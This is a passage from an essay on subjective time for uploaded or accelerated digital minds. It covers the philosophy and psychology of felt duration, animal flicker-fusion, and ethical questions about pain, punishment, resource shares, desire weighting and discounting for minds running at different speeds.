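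His conclusion depends on what he calls the atomic view, that each experience presents a short stretch of events all at once and a longer experience is just a series of these atoms. The philosopher Barry Dainton holds instead that hearing a melody is a process with parts, one for each note. On that view, a longer experience could have its own felt length, so the fourth premise could be true.

Lee uses a film to show that two minds can have matching experiences at different rates. His example gives the shorter version to Quickly, which reverses the roles set by his own definition. With the roles corrected, Quickly watches a two-hour film, Slowly watches it at double speed, and their experiences can match from beginning to end. An upload at k = 1,000 could watch the same film in 7.2 seconds. By Lee's reasoning, it would have the whole sequence of experiences without feeling that they went by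 quickly, because none of them includes its own external speed.

If Lee is right, no such quantity as felt time exists, so an upload at k = 1,000 doesn't have a thousand times as much of it per hour. Instead, in each hour it has the thoughts and sensations of 1,000 ordinary hours and would judge that 1,000 hours had passed. Lee acknowledges problems with this replacement for felt length. A person's impression of how long something lasted can change from one moment to the next, and someone disoriented by pain may form no impression at all.

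Even without the atomic view, it is hard to say what a thousand hours of subjective time would feel like. Gilden (2025), in *The Feeling of Time*, argues that people feel durations of only a couple of seconds and work out longer ones from memory by counting. Nobody feels a year as a single length, so a statement that half a minute would "feel like a year" to an upload must describe either a judgement or a sum of very many short feelings.

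### Pausing a mind between steps

The case of a paused upload seems to support the third premise. If technicians stop an upload mid-sentence and restart it the next morning in a sealed virtual world, it continues the sentence and remembers no gap. Its k was zero all night, and nothing suggests that it felt the hours pass.

The pauses can also be very short. Suppose a computer simulates each 100 microseconds of brain time in 0.1 microseconds, then waits 99.9 microseconds before the next step. It computes at k = 1,000, but the waits reduce the upload's overall k to 1. If the engineers remove the waits, the overall k rises to 1,000, although each step takes as long to compute as before. The slow and fast runs differ only in idle time, so if idle time adds no felt duration, the slow run doesn't feel longer than the fast one.

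This is close to what happens when someone lowers a processor's clock speed. The signals within each step travel about as fast as before, but the processor waits longer between steps. The paused mind is a realistic model of this way of slowing an upload down, and for that case it supports the third premise better than the Turing machine does. It is less relevant to a biological brain running slowly, where the signals themselves would travel more slowly.

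The argument assumes that experience stops during a wait. Mogensen notes that experience might instead work like a liquid crystal screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If an upload's experience worked that way, a pause would prolong whatever it was feeling. Campero and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. It seems strange to say that the experience lasts 1,000 years, since the mind forms no thought or memory in that time. But for the same reason, we couldn't rule it out by asking the mind afterward.

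If experience does stop during the waits, the slow upload is conscious for only a thousandth of each second. Removing the waits would then make it conscious for a thousand times as much external time. This is the only version of the inference that works without a special notion of felt duration, but it applies only if the slow run has gaps. If an upload already ran steadily at k = 1, speeding it up would not increase the amount of external time during which it is conscious. Some researchers have written as if human consciousness has gaps between frames, but Mogensen thinks their evidence shows only that its content changes in jumps.

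### The free-fall experiment

People who have been in car crashes often say that everything happened in slow motion. *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether frightened people perceive events more finely or only remember them as longer.

The researchers built a wrist-worn display that switched rapidly between a two-digit number and its negative image. At slow rates people can read the number, but above a certain rate the two images blend into a uniform glow. They measured this threshold for each participant on the ground. It averaged 47 milliseconds per cycle for 13 people tested by day and 33 milliseconds for seven tested at night. They then set the display six milliseconds faster than the participant could read and dropped the participant backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds.

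Seven of the participants also estimated the length of the fall with a stopwatch. After watching someone else jump, but before jumping themselves, they imagined the fall and timed it at 2.17 seconds on average. Afterwards they replayed their own fall from memory and timed it at 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer.

If vision had also sped up by 36 per cent, a typical daytime display with a cycle of 41 milliseconds would have looked like one with a cycle of 56, comfortably above the threshold. The researchers calculated that participants would then have scored 79 per cent on reading the digits, but they did no better than people who took the same test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues concluded that fear makes people form richer memories, which make the fall seem longer when they look back.

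The figure of 36 per cent overstates how far people misjudged the fall, because it compares the remembered fall with an imagined one. The remembered fall was only 19 per cent longer than the real one, and the imagined fall was 13 per cent shorter, so about half of the difference comes from the short baseline. The experiment was also small, and each person fell only once. A later review, *The mind's clock in sport*, gives the fall's duration as about two minutes, but a free fall that long would cover some 70 kilometres without air resistance.

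The result is good evidence against the perceptual-sampling account of slow motion, at least for this kind of fear, but it doesn't show that the slowing happens only in memory. Phillips objects that the researchers assumed a real change in felt time must sharpen the senses. In his account, fear could speed up people's thoughts without changing their eyesight. He cites 1970s interviews with people who had believed they were about to die. Among them, 78 per cent reported a change in the passage of time, nearly always a slowing, and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts. The experiment didn't measure the speed of thought, so it doesn't distinguish his explanation from the one based on memory.

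An upload at k = 1,000 would have passed the test easily if its camera had been fast enough. Each 41-millisecond cycle would have lasted 41 subjective seconds, and the fall more than 41 subjective minutes. The participants couldn't read the digits, which suggests that fear hadn't sped up their whole brains. A whole-brain speedup would have made them a good model for an upload.

### Flicker and the felt time of animals

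Animals offer another way to study felt time, because their senses work at different speeds. A flickering light looks steady above a certain rate, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. This rate is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 15 for a leatherback turtle, 80 for a dog and 146 for a pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating bird. If felt time were proportional to this rate, a second would feel 2.4 times as long to the flycatcher as to a person.

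Jason Schukraft examines this idea in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* (2020). The argument for it starts from evolution. Fine-grained vision uses energy, so it benefits an animal only if the animal can react to what it sees. If the reaction requires a conscious decision, faster vision is of little use without faster thinking. A ground squirrel that spots a predator must decide whether to run and which alarm call to give, so its threshold of 120 might go with a faster stream of experience.

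But many quick reactions don't need consciousness. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel the pain, and a fly's pursuit of its prey seems to follow simple built-in rules. A person's threshold also falls in dim light, though time doesn't feel faster in a dark room. For this reason Schukraft considers only each species' highest threshold. Even then the ranking is strange, with salmon at 72, trout at only 27, and humans, at 60, between hermit crabs and locusts.

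Schukraft puts the chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt time under ideal conditions at about 40 per cent. He thinks it 45 per cent likely that humans ever experience real changes in felt time. If they do, he gives a 90 per cent chance that species differ too, and if they don't, 55 per cent. Together these give a 71 per cent chance that species differ. If species do differ, he gives a 55 per cent chance that flicker tracks the difference, and multiplying the two gives 39 per cent. These are personal estimates, but they show that he doubts the link with flicker as much as he doubts that felt time varies at all.

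The free-fall experiment adds to that doubt, although Rethink Priorities notes that the participants knew they were safe. But in a 2012 study by Hagura and colleagues, felt duration and the speed of vision did change together. Just before people made a rapid reaching movement, images seemed to last longer, flicker seemed slower, and people detected more letters in a fast sequence.

Flicker would be an even poorer guide to subjective time in an upload than in an animal. A thousandfold speedup would raise a human threshold to 60,000 flashes a second, but only if the upload had a fast enough camera. An upload listening to music in the dark would have no flicker threshold to measure, though its k would still be 1,000.

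### Why human distortions are poor guides to uploads

When time seems to slow down for a person, one part of the mind has usually changed relative to the others. Many psychologists model human timing as a pacemaker that sends out pulses and a counter that adds them up. Fever, fear and stimulant drugs seem to make the pacemaker run faster. If the pacemaker ran 20 per cent faster while the rest of the brain kept its usual speed, a person would think a minute had passed after 50 seconds.

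An upload at k = 1,000 has a pacemaker that runs a thousand times faster, but its thoughts, senses and memory speed up by the same factor. A subjective minute therefore contains the usual number of pulses and thoughts. The upload doesn't experience the mismatch that makes time drag for a frightened person, unless it looks at something outside that hasn't sped up.

Human distortions are also small, and they vary in direction. The card-sorting estimates differed by a factor of 1.7. In another study Phillips cites, people moving towards a precipice thought five seconds had passed after 3.37 seconds, compared with 4.22 for people moving away from it. *The mind's clock in sport* reports that among novice skydivers, the more frightened remembered the jump as longer and the more excited remembered it as shorter. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* states its main result in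 its title. None of these people lived through noticeably more or less subjective time than the clock showed, so their reports can't show how felt duration changes with k.

An upload would probably come closest to a human distortion of time if its speed changed while it was watching the room. If k jumped from 1 to 1,000, people would seem to freeze in mid-step, and the upload might say, like a crash survivor, both that the world had slowed down and that its own thoughts had sped up. The impression might not last, since Mogensen expects time to seem neither fast nor slow to a mind that perceives the world as it normally does. After some subjective years at k = 1,000, the upload might expect a mug to take seven subjective minutes to fall. Phillips credits Lee with pointing out that a mind that speeds up gradually, without losing consciousness, needs more careful thought than two minds that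 have always run at different speeds.

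## Whether subjective time counts in ethics

Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer a rule for deciding how much an hour of an accelerated mind's experience matters, which they call the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Where an experience's length is "of basic normative significance", the principle is that "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They state the principle without arguing for it.

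Suppose an upload at k = 1,000 is in pain for 3.6 seconds of wall-clock time. Under the principle, this counts as an hour of pain, because it lasts 3,600 subjective seconds. If a person beside the computer is in pain for the same 3.6 seconds, it counts as 3.6 seconds of pain. This holds even if the upload misjudges the time, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean the duration that k measures.

The phrase "of basic normative significance" limits the principle to cases where duration matters in itself. A late train usually matters because the passengers miss appointments, and the principle does not apply to that kind of harm.

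### Pain relief and prison sentences

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. The principle that subjective time counts implies that it usually is. Suppose a technician needs one minute to relieve either pain. Helping the human first leaves an upload at k = 1,000 in pain for another 16.7 subjective hours, while helping the upload first leaves the human in pain for one more minute. If the badness of pain is its intensity multiplied by its subjective duration, the upload should come first unless the human's pain is more than 1,000 times as intense.

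That answer assumes the pain continues until somebody intervenes. If the upload has a headache that would pass after a subjective hour, it will be over before the technician can reach the keyboard, so the human should come first. The technician could also pause the upload, treat the human and then come back, since no subjective time passes at k = 0.

The other case is an upload sentenced to four years in prison. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that four objective years might be many millennia for the prisoner, while four subjective years might be over in a couple of days. At k = 1,000, the prisoner would experience four objective years as 4,000 years, and would serve four subjective years in 35 external hours.

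The right clock depends on the purpose of the prison sentence. If the punishment consists of what the prisoner experiences, the principle favours four subjective years. If the court wants to protect the public, that sentence protects human neighbours for only 35 hours, though neighbours who also run at k = 1,000 are protected for four subjective years. The court could satisfy both aims by holding the upload at k = 1 for four external years. That might be a harsh penalty in its own right, because the prisoner's friends who run at k = 1,000 would live through 4,000 years in the meantime.

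### Why subjective time seems to count

Jason Schukraft, who studied flicker thresholds in animals, defends subjective time on grounds of consistency, according to *The subject in subjective time*. We already value pleasure and pain as the subject experiences them. A doctor asks the patient how bad a pain is, so it would be odd to switch to an outside measure for its length. The essay considers this argument incomplete because duration also measures how much of an experience there is, which could be an external fact even if the experience is private. The argument also gives little guidance on goods other than pleasure, such as a long friendship.

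The essay relies more on a thought experiment from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and remember that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. If we measured wellbeing in external time, that life would count for no more than a few minutes in an average mood. Few people could accept this about their own lives. The accelerated life also seems to matter far more than decades that a game only planted in your memory, presumably because you really experienced its joys and griefs.

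In the Felicifia discussion that Tomasik opened in 2011, Pablo Stafforini gave a simpler reason. He thought that a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges outcomes by pleasure and pain alone, should care only about the computation and not its speed. A faster run contains the same pain in less wall-clock time. Tomasik agreed that if a "happiness algorithm" takes 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. Stafforini also wrote that changing the speed would change the experience's subjective duration, but when subjective time is defined by k, changing the speed changes the external duration instead.

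Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take the same position in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, while running it twice produces twice as much experience. Two runs of the upload's painful hour would therefore count as two hours of pain, even if both were over in 7.2 seconds.

Tomasik considered applying the idea to animals by weighting their welfare by how often their neurons fire. In one theoretical model, a mouse's neurons fire 6.18 times a second and a human's 1.68 times, so a mouse's experiences would get 3.7 times the weight of a human's. He doubted that average firing rate was a good guide to the speed of experience, and an effect this small might not be a priority.

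Another poster, DanielLC, argued that external time can't be the right measure because observers in relative motion disagree about it. Mogensen notes that measuring by a clock that travels with the sufferer avoids this problem.

### Mogensen's case against felt duration

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen disputes the claim that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is worse. He argues that no known account of felt duration makes this claim plausible, and that some good accounts suggest it is false.

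The question also matters for ordinary people, because time tends to drag when they are in pain and pass quickly when they are enjoying themselves. Mogensen notes that if felt duration counted, this difference could explain why some philosophers think an hour of suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle would not explain this view, because k is about 1 in both hours.

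Mogensen first argues that merely believing an experience was longer or shorter does not change how good or bad it was. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, and he examines the two accounts of felt duration that he finds most attractive.

#### The speed of thought

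One account holds that time feels slow when our thoughts run fast compared with events around us. Suppose two people feel equally intense pain for ten seconds, but one person's thoughts and memories run faster. Mogensen sees no reason why this difference alone should make that person's pain worse. Faster thinking might give someone more opportunity to dread what comes next, but he would expect the dread to make the pain more intense, and the two pains here are equally intense.

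A defender could reply that the speed of thought sounds unimportant only until we learn that felt duration consists of it, just as the firing of nerve cells sounds unimportant until we learn that it is pain. Mogensen thinks the comparison fails because we know from experience what pain is like and why it matters, whatever neuroscience tells us about it, but we have no such clear understanding of felt duration. If the best analysis reduces felt duration to something trivial, he concludes, it probably seemed important only because the idea was vague.

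The account also makes it hard to compare different kinds of mind, because thought has no natural unit. Mogensen likens the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Comparing an upload with the brain it came from is easier, since both go through the same steps.

#### The number of frames

The other account holds that consciousness comes in separate frames, and that time feels longer when there are more of them. Mogensen objects to treating more frames of pain as more pain, because a mind with a continuous stream of experience would have no definite number of frames, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken period of consciousness. If it has one per period, counting frames would make eight hours of pain no worse than one second, provided the mind was unconscious before and after.

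So we need some reason why dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse. Mogensen suggests two possibilities, and neither gets very far.

A mind with faster frames might feel more detail in a pain. Suppose a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A mind with slow frames might blur this into a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A mind with fast frames would feel both levels, with an average badness of 34, so its pain would be 36 per cent worse. But nobody knows whether slow frames average pain in this way, and this difference would not arise with a steady pain.

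Alternatively, there might be unconscious gaps between frames, which would shrink as the frames came faster. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps completely makes a pain worse by a factor of at most

**1 + y/x**

If frames and gaps are equally long, closing the gaps could at most double how bad the pain is. For the pain to become 1,000 times as bad, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. *The subject in subjective time* mentions a suggestion from Michael St. Jules that avoids this limit: if frames take no time, any number of them can fit into a second. Mogensen's more basic objection is that, even if there are gaps, closing them makes the pain worse by filling more clock time with it, so external duration is still what counts.

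He uses the argument to challenge anyone who believes that felt duration matters to explain what felt duration is. He doesn't claim to have proved that no better account exists.

### Whether the argument reaches the principle

Bostrom and Yudkowsky could accept all this, because their principle concerns the amount of mental processing, not how long it feels. They would still need a reason to count processing. For many people, the reason comes from cases like Simone's, in which a computer reruns a recorded life at different speeds. If all the experiences match, it seems the pleasures and pains in them should be worth the same.

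Besides objecting that the match depends on how we pair the moments, Mogensen gives a counterexample. Imagine a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for one second, and another that feels the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment in the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, and neither mind could tell the two moments in any pair apart. Yet two seconds of steady pain are surely worse than one.

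This shows that matching experiences don't always have equal value, but it doesn't refute the principle. If both minds run at the same speed, the longer pain takes twice as much computation, so it is also worse under the principle. If the two-second pain is the same computation run at half speed, the two pains are equally bad under the principle, and it is much less obvious that the longer one is worse.

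Counting external time also has awkward results. An hour of subjective pleasure takes 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000 and nearly six weeks at k = 0.001. If external duration determined its value, the slow run would be a million times as valuable, and the easiest way to improve a happy upload's life might be to slow it down. The hardware for one upload at k = 1,000 could also run roughly a thousand uploads at k = 1. Measured by external time, 3.6 seconds of pain for all of them would be a thousand times as much pain as 3.6 seconds for the single fast upload, although the machine would do the same amount of work.

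Mogensen finds external duration a more plausible measure than it first appears, but he doesn't argue that it is the right one. In a 2023 working-paper version, he also takes seriously the possibility that neither subjective nor external duration matters in itself. Longer pains might normally be worse because of some deeper property that isn't essentially about time. That property could be the number of computational steps, which would bring his view close to Tomasik's.

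#### Adding up wellbeing by the subject's own time

*The subject in subjective time*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a direct reply to Mogensen. It contrasts two ways of thinking about wellbeing. In the "container view", wellbeing is a quantity in the world, and people are the places where it is found. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at external time t, the total is

**∫ E(t) dt**

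In the "subject view", wellbeing matters because it happens to someone, so we should add it up over the amount of subject it happens to. If T(t) is how far the subject's own stream of thought has progressed by time t, and T′(t) is the rate of that progress, the total becomes

**∫ E(t) T′(t) dt**

For an upload running at a steady speed, T′ equals k. If E is −1 throughout the 3.6 seconds of pain, the total is −3.6 on the container view and −3,600 on the subject view.

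The essay suggests that Mogensen's example misleads us because it makes us think of ordinary racing thoughts. If somebody sped up a person's thoughts one kind at a time, the person would eventually stop noticing racing thoughts and see the world slow down instead. At that point the change would have extended to the thinker. In an exchange the essay reports, Mogensen responded that we might identify with our feelings as easily as with our thoughts. In that case the speed of thought would have no obvious role.

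The essay's answer is that adding up feelings second by second may be the wrong way to measure them. Suppose a brain processes a certain amount of a hormone during an experience. At half speed, it would process the same amount. But if we measured the hormone in use every second and added the readings, the total would double, because we would count each molecule twice as many times.

This argument works if pain is like a quantity that passes through the mind. But pain could equally be a state the mind is in, like the temperature of a room. A room that stays hot for two hours instead of one is hot for twice as long, and counting both hours is not double counting. The essay leaves this question open and lists unchanging mental states among the possible counterexamples to its view.

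### Fast minds and fair shares

If subjective time counts, a fast mind could gain far more welfare per calendar year than any human. An extra calendar year for a mind at k = 1,000 would be worth a thousand years of life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list speed among nine ways a digital mind might become a "super-beneficiary", a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own wellbeing. They expect that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people if they had enough hardware.

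Running a mind faster doesn't lower the cost of each subjective year, and near the limits of the technology it raises it. But it does let one individual use more subjective years in a given period of wall-clock time. A rich upload could buy a thousand extra years of life before next January by renting faster hardware, which no human can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this matters even to someone who thinks we should benefit existing individuals but have no reason to create new ones.

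A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper confuses individuals with groups. The paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals, but one of its reasons for expecting them is that digital minds will probably outnumber people. A large population can have a strong collective claim even if no member gains more than a human would. The objection seems right about population size but doesn't apply to speed, because a single upload can live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

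Suppose a human and an upload at k = 1,000 share an income. If they split it equally every external year, the upload has a thousandth as much to spend per subjective year as the human. If they split it by subjective years lived, the upload gets 99.9 per cent. The upload could argue that it has a thousand years of expenses in each external year, and the human could reply that the upload would have fewer if it slowed down.

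Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds multiplied quickly and everyone received the same payment, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the aim were equal benefit instead, most of the money would go to digital minds, since the sum that buys a human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

On a simple utilitarian calculation, it would be best to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By the utilitarian standard, this is 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be over 90 per cent as good for humans as if humans kept everything, because digital minds would make the economy much richer.

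The later *Propositions* suggests several minimum shares for humanity, and considers the case for larger shares weaker. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.0008 per cent, about a twelfth of the share in the compromise. A more generous suggestion is ten per cent for humanity as a whole, a thousand times the compromise share.

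People would also need to keep their share for the rest of their lives. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate but on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At k = 1,000, an 80-year human life spans 80,000 subjective years. One upheaval per subjective century would mean 800 in that lifetime, or about one every five weeks. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace.

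### How long a desire has lasted

Some philosophers value the satisfaction of desires as well as, or instead of, pleasant experience. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom asks whether a desire should count for more if someone has held it for longer. He treats a desire as satisfied when what the person wanted comes about, even if they never find out.

Bostrom's main example concerns two people who live for two hours each. Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow for her whole life. Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. After they die, you have to paint the wall one colour. Bostrom argues for yellow, because Alice and Bob matter equally, and yellow satisfies Alice completely while blue or green would satisfy Bob for only half his life. If each desire counted the same however long it lasted, Bob would gain influence just by changing his mind. If his favourite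 colour had drifted gradually from blue to green, he would have had infinitely many desires.

Bostrom divides each life into subjective minutes and gives every minute equal weight, so a desire's ethical weight is proportional to its subjective duration, other things being equal. Yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each. If a second person shares Bob's desires, all three colours tie at 120. With a third, blue and green should get 180 each. The paper gives 160, but this slip doesn't affect the result.

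Bostrom weights desires by subjective minutes because using external time would reward people for doing nothing. An upload could make any wish count for more by being paused for a few centuries, and someone who wanted to be king could eventually earn the throne through dreamless sleep. He adds that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between steps, so its desires should also gain weight more slowly. As with felt duration, this argument works best for a computer that slows down by pausing between steps.

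His subjective time isn't quite the same as the time k measures. It stops during dreamless sleep, although the sleeper's brain runs at its normal speed. It continues for a meditator who holds one unchanging thought for an hour, because staying aware takes constant activity in the brain.

The rule gives fast minds enormous influence. If Bob were an upload who ran at k = 1,000 during the second hour, green would get 60,000 units, and it would take more than 500 people like Alice to outweigh him. In a note, Bostrom mentions a variant that divides each desire's weight by the length of the person's life. Dividing by subjective length would let Alice win by 1 to 0.999, because Bob spent a small part of his life wanting blue.

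Bostrom also stresses that the rule holds only "other things being equal". He imagines a sailor who wanted a burial at sea all his life, but decided in his last week that he would rather be buried next to his wife in the churchyard. The rule appears to favour the sea, but the later wish may be better informed, or may reflect what the sailor had really wanted all along. This is a reasonable defence of the churchyard, but it wouldn't help Alice against the fast version of Bob, whose wish could be as well informed as hers.

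### Discounting by either clock

Many people discount the future, which means that they give a benefit less weight the later it will come. A mind whose k isn't 1 has to discount by one clock or the other. Suppose it divides a benefit's value by 1.03 for each year of delay. If a benefit worth V will arrive in t external years, its present value is

**by external time: V / 1.03ᵗ**

**by subjective time: V / 1.03ᵏᵗ**

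The next table applies these formulas to a benefit of $100.

| External delay | Discounted by external time | By subjective time, k = 1,000 | By subjective time, k = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | $99.99 | $92.23 | $100.00 |
| One month | $99.75 | $8.52 | $100.00 |
| One year | $97.09 | about 1.5 billionths of a cent | $100.00 |
| One century | $5.20 | practically nothing | $99.70 |

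At this rate, a benefit loses half its value with every 23.4 years of delay. An upload at k = 1,000 lives through 23.4 subjective years in under nine external days. If it discounts by subjective time, it would prefer one dollar now to a trillion dollars one external year from now.

An agent that discounts by its own time can also change its preferences by changing its speed. Suppose it discounts at 3% a year and can have $100 now or $200 in one external year. If it will run at k = 1,000 in the meantime, it should take the $100. If it plans to spend the year paused, it should wait, because the $200 keeps its full value. An agent that discounts by external time at the same rate values the later payment at $194 and waits in both cases.

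The right clock may depend on the reason for discounting. Impatience presumably depends on subjective time, because a fast mind experiences a longer wait for the benefit. The risk of a fire destroying its computer and the interest a bank pays both depend on external time. A fast, impatient mind would therefore have good reason to borrow from ordinary people. It would willingly pay three per cent a month, a rate that would attract human lenders, because it lives through 83 subjective years each month.

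In Bostrom's paper, desires raise a further complication because people usually want their future selves to do well, so satisfying a later self also satisfies the wishes of all the earlier ones. If people discount their future welfare by a few per cent a year, the oldest wishes count for very little, and the total weight levels off after roughly a normal human lifespan. An upload at k = 1,000 would reach that point in about a month of external time if it discounted by subjective time, but if it discounted by external time, the weight would keep rising noticeably for about 80,000 subjective years.

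A society of fast and slow minds would find it hard to agree on long-term projects if everyone discounted by their own time. A benefit due next year would be worth $97 to a human and almost nothing to an upload at k = 1,000, even if both were equally patient by their own clocks. External time would at least give them a common measure. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle doesn't settle which time to use for discounting, because it concerns how long an experience lasts, not how far in the future it is.
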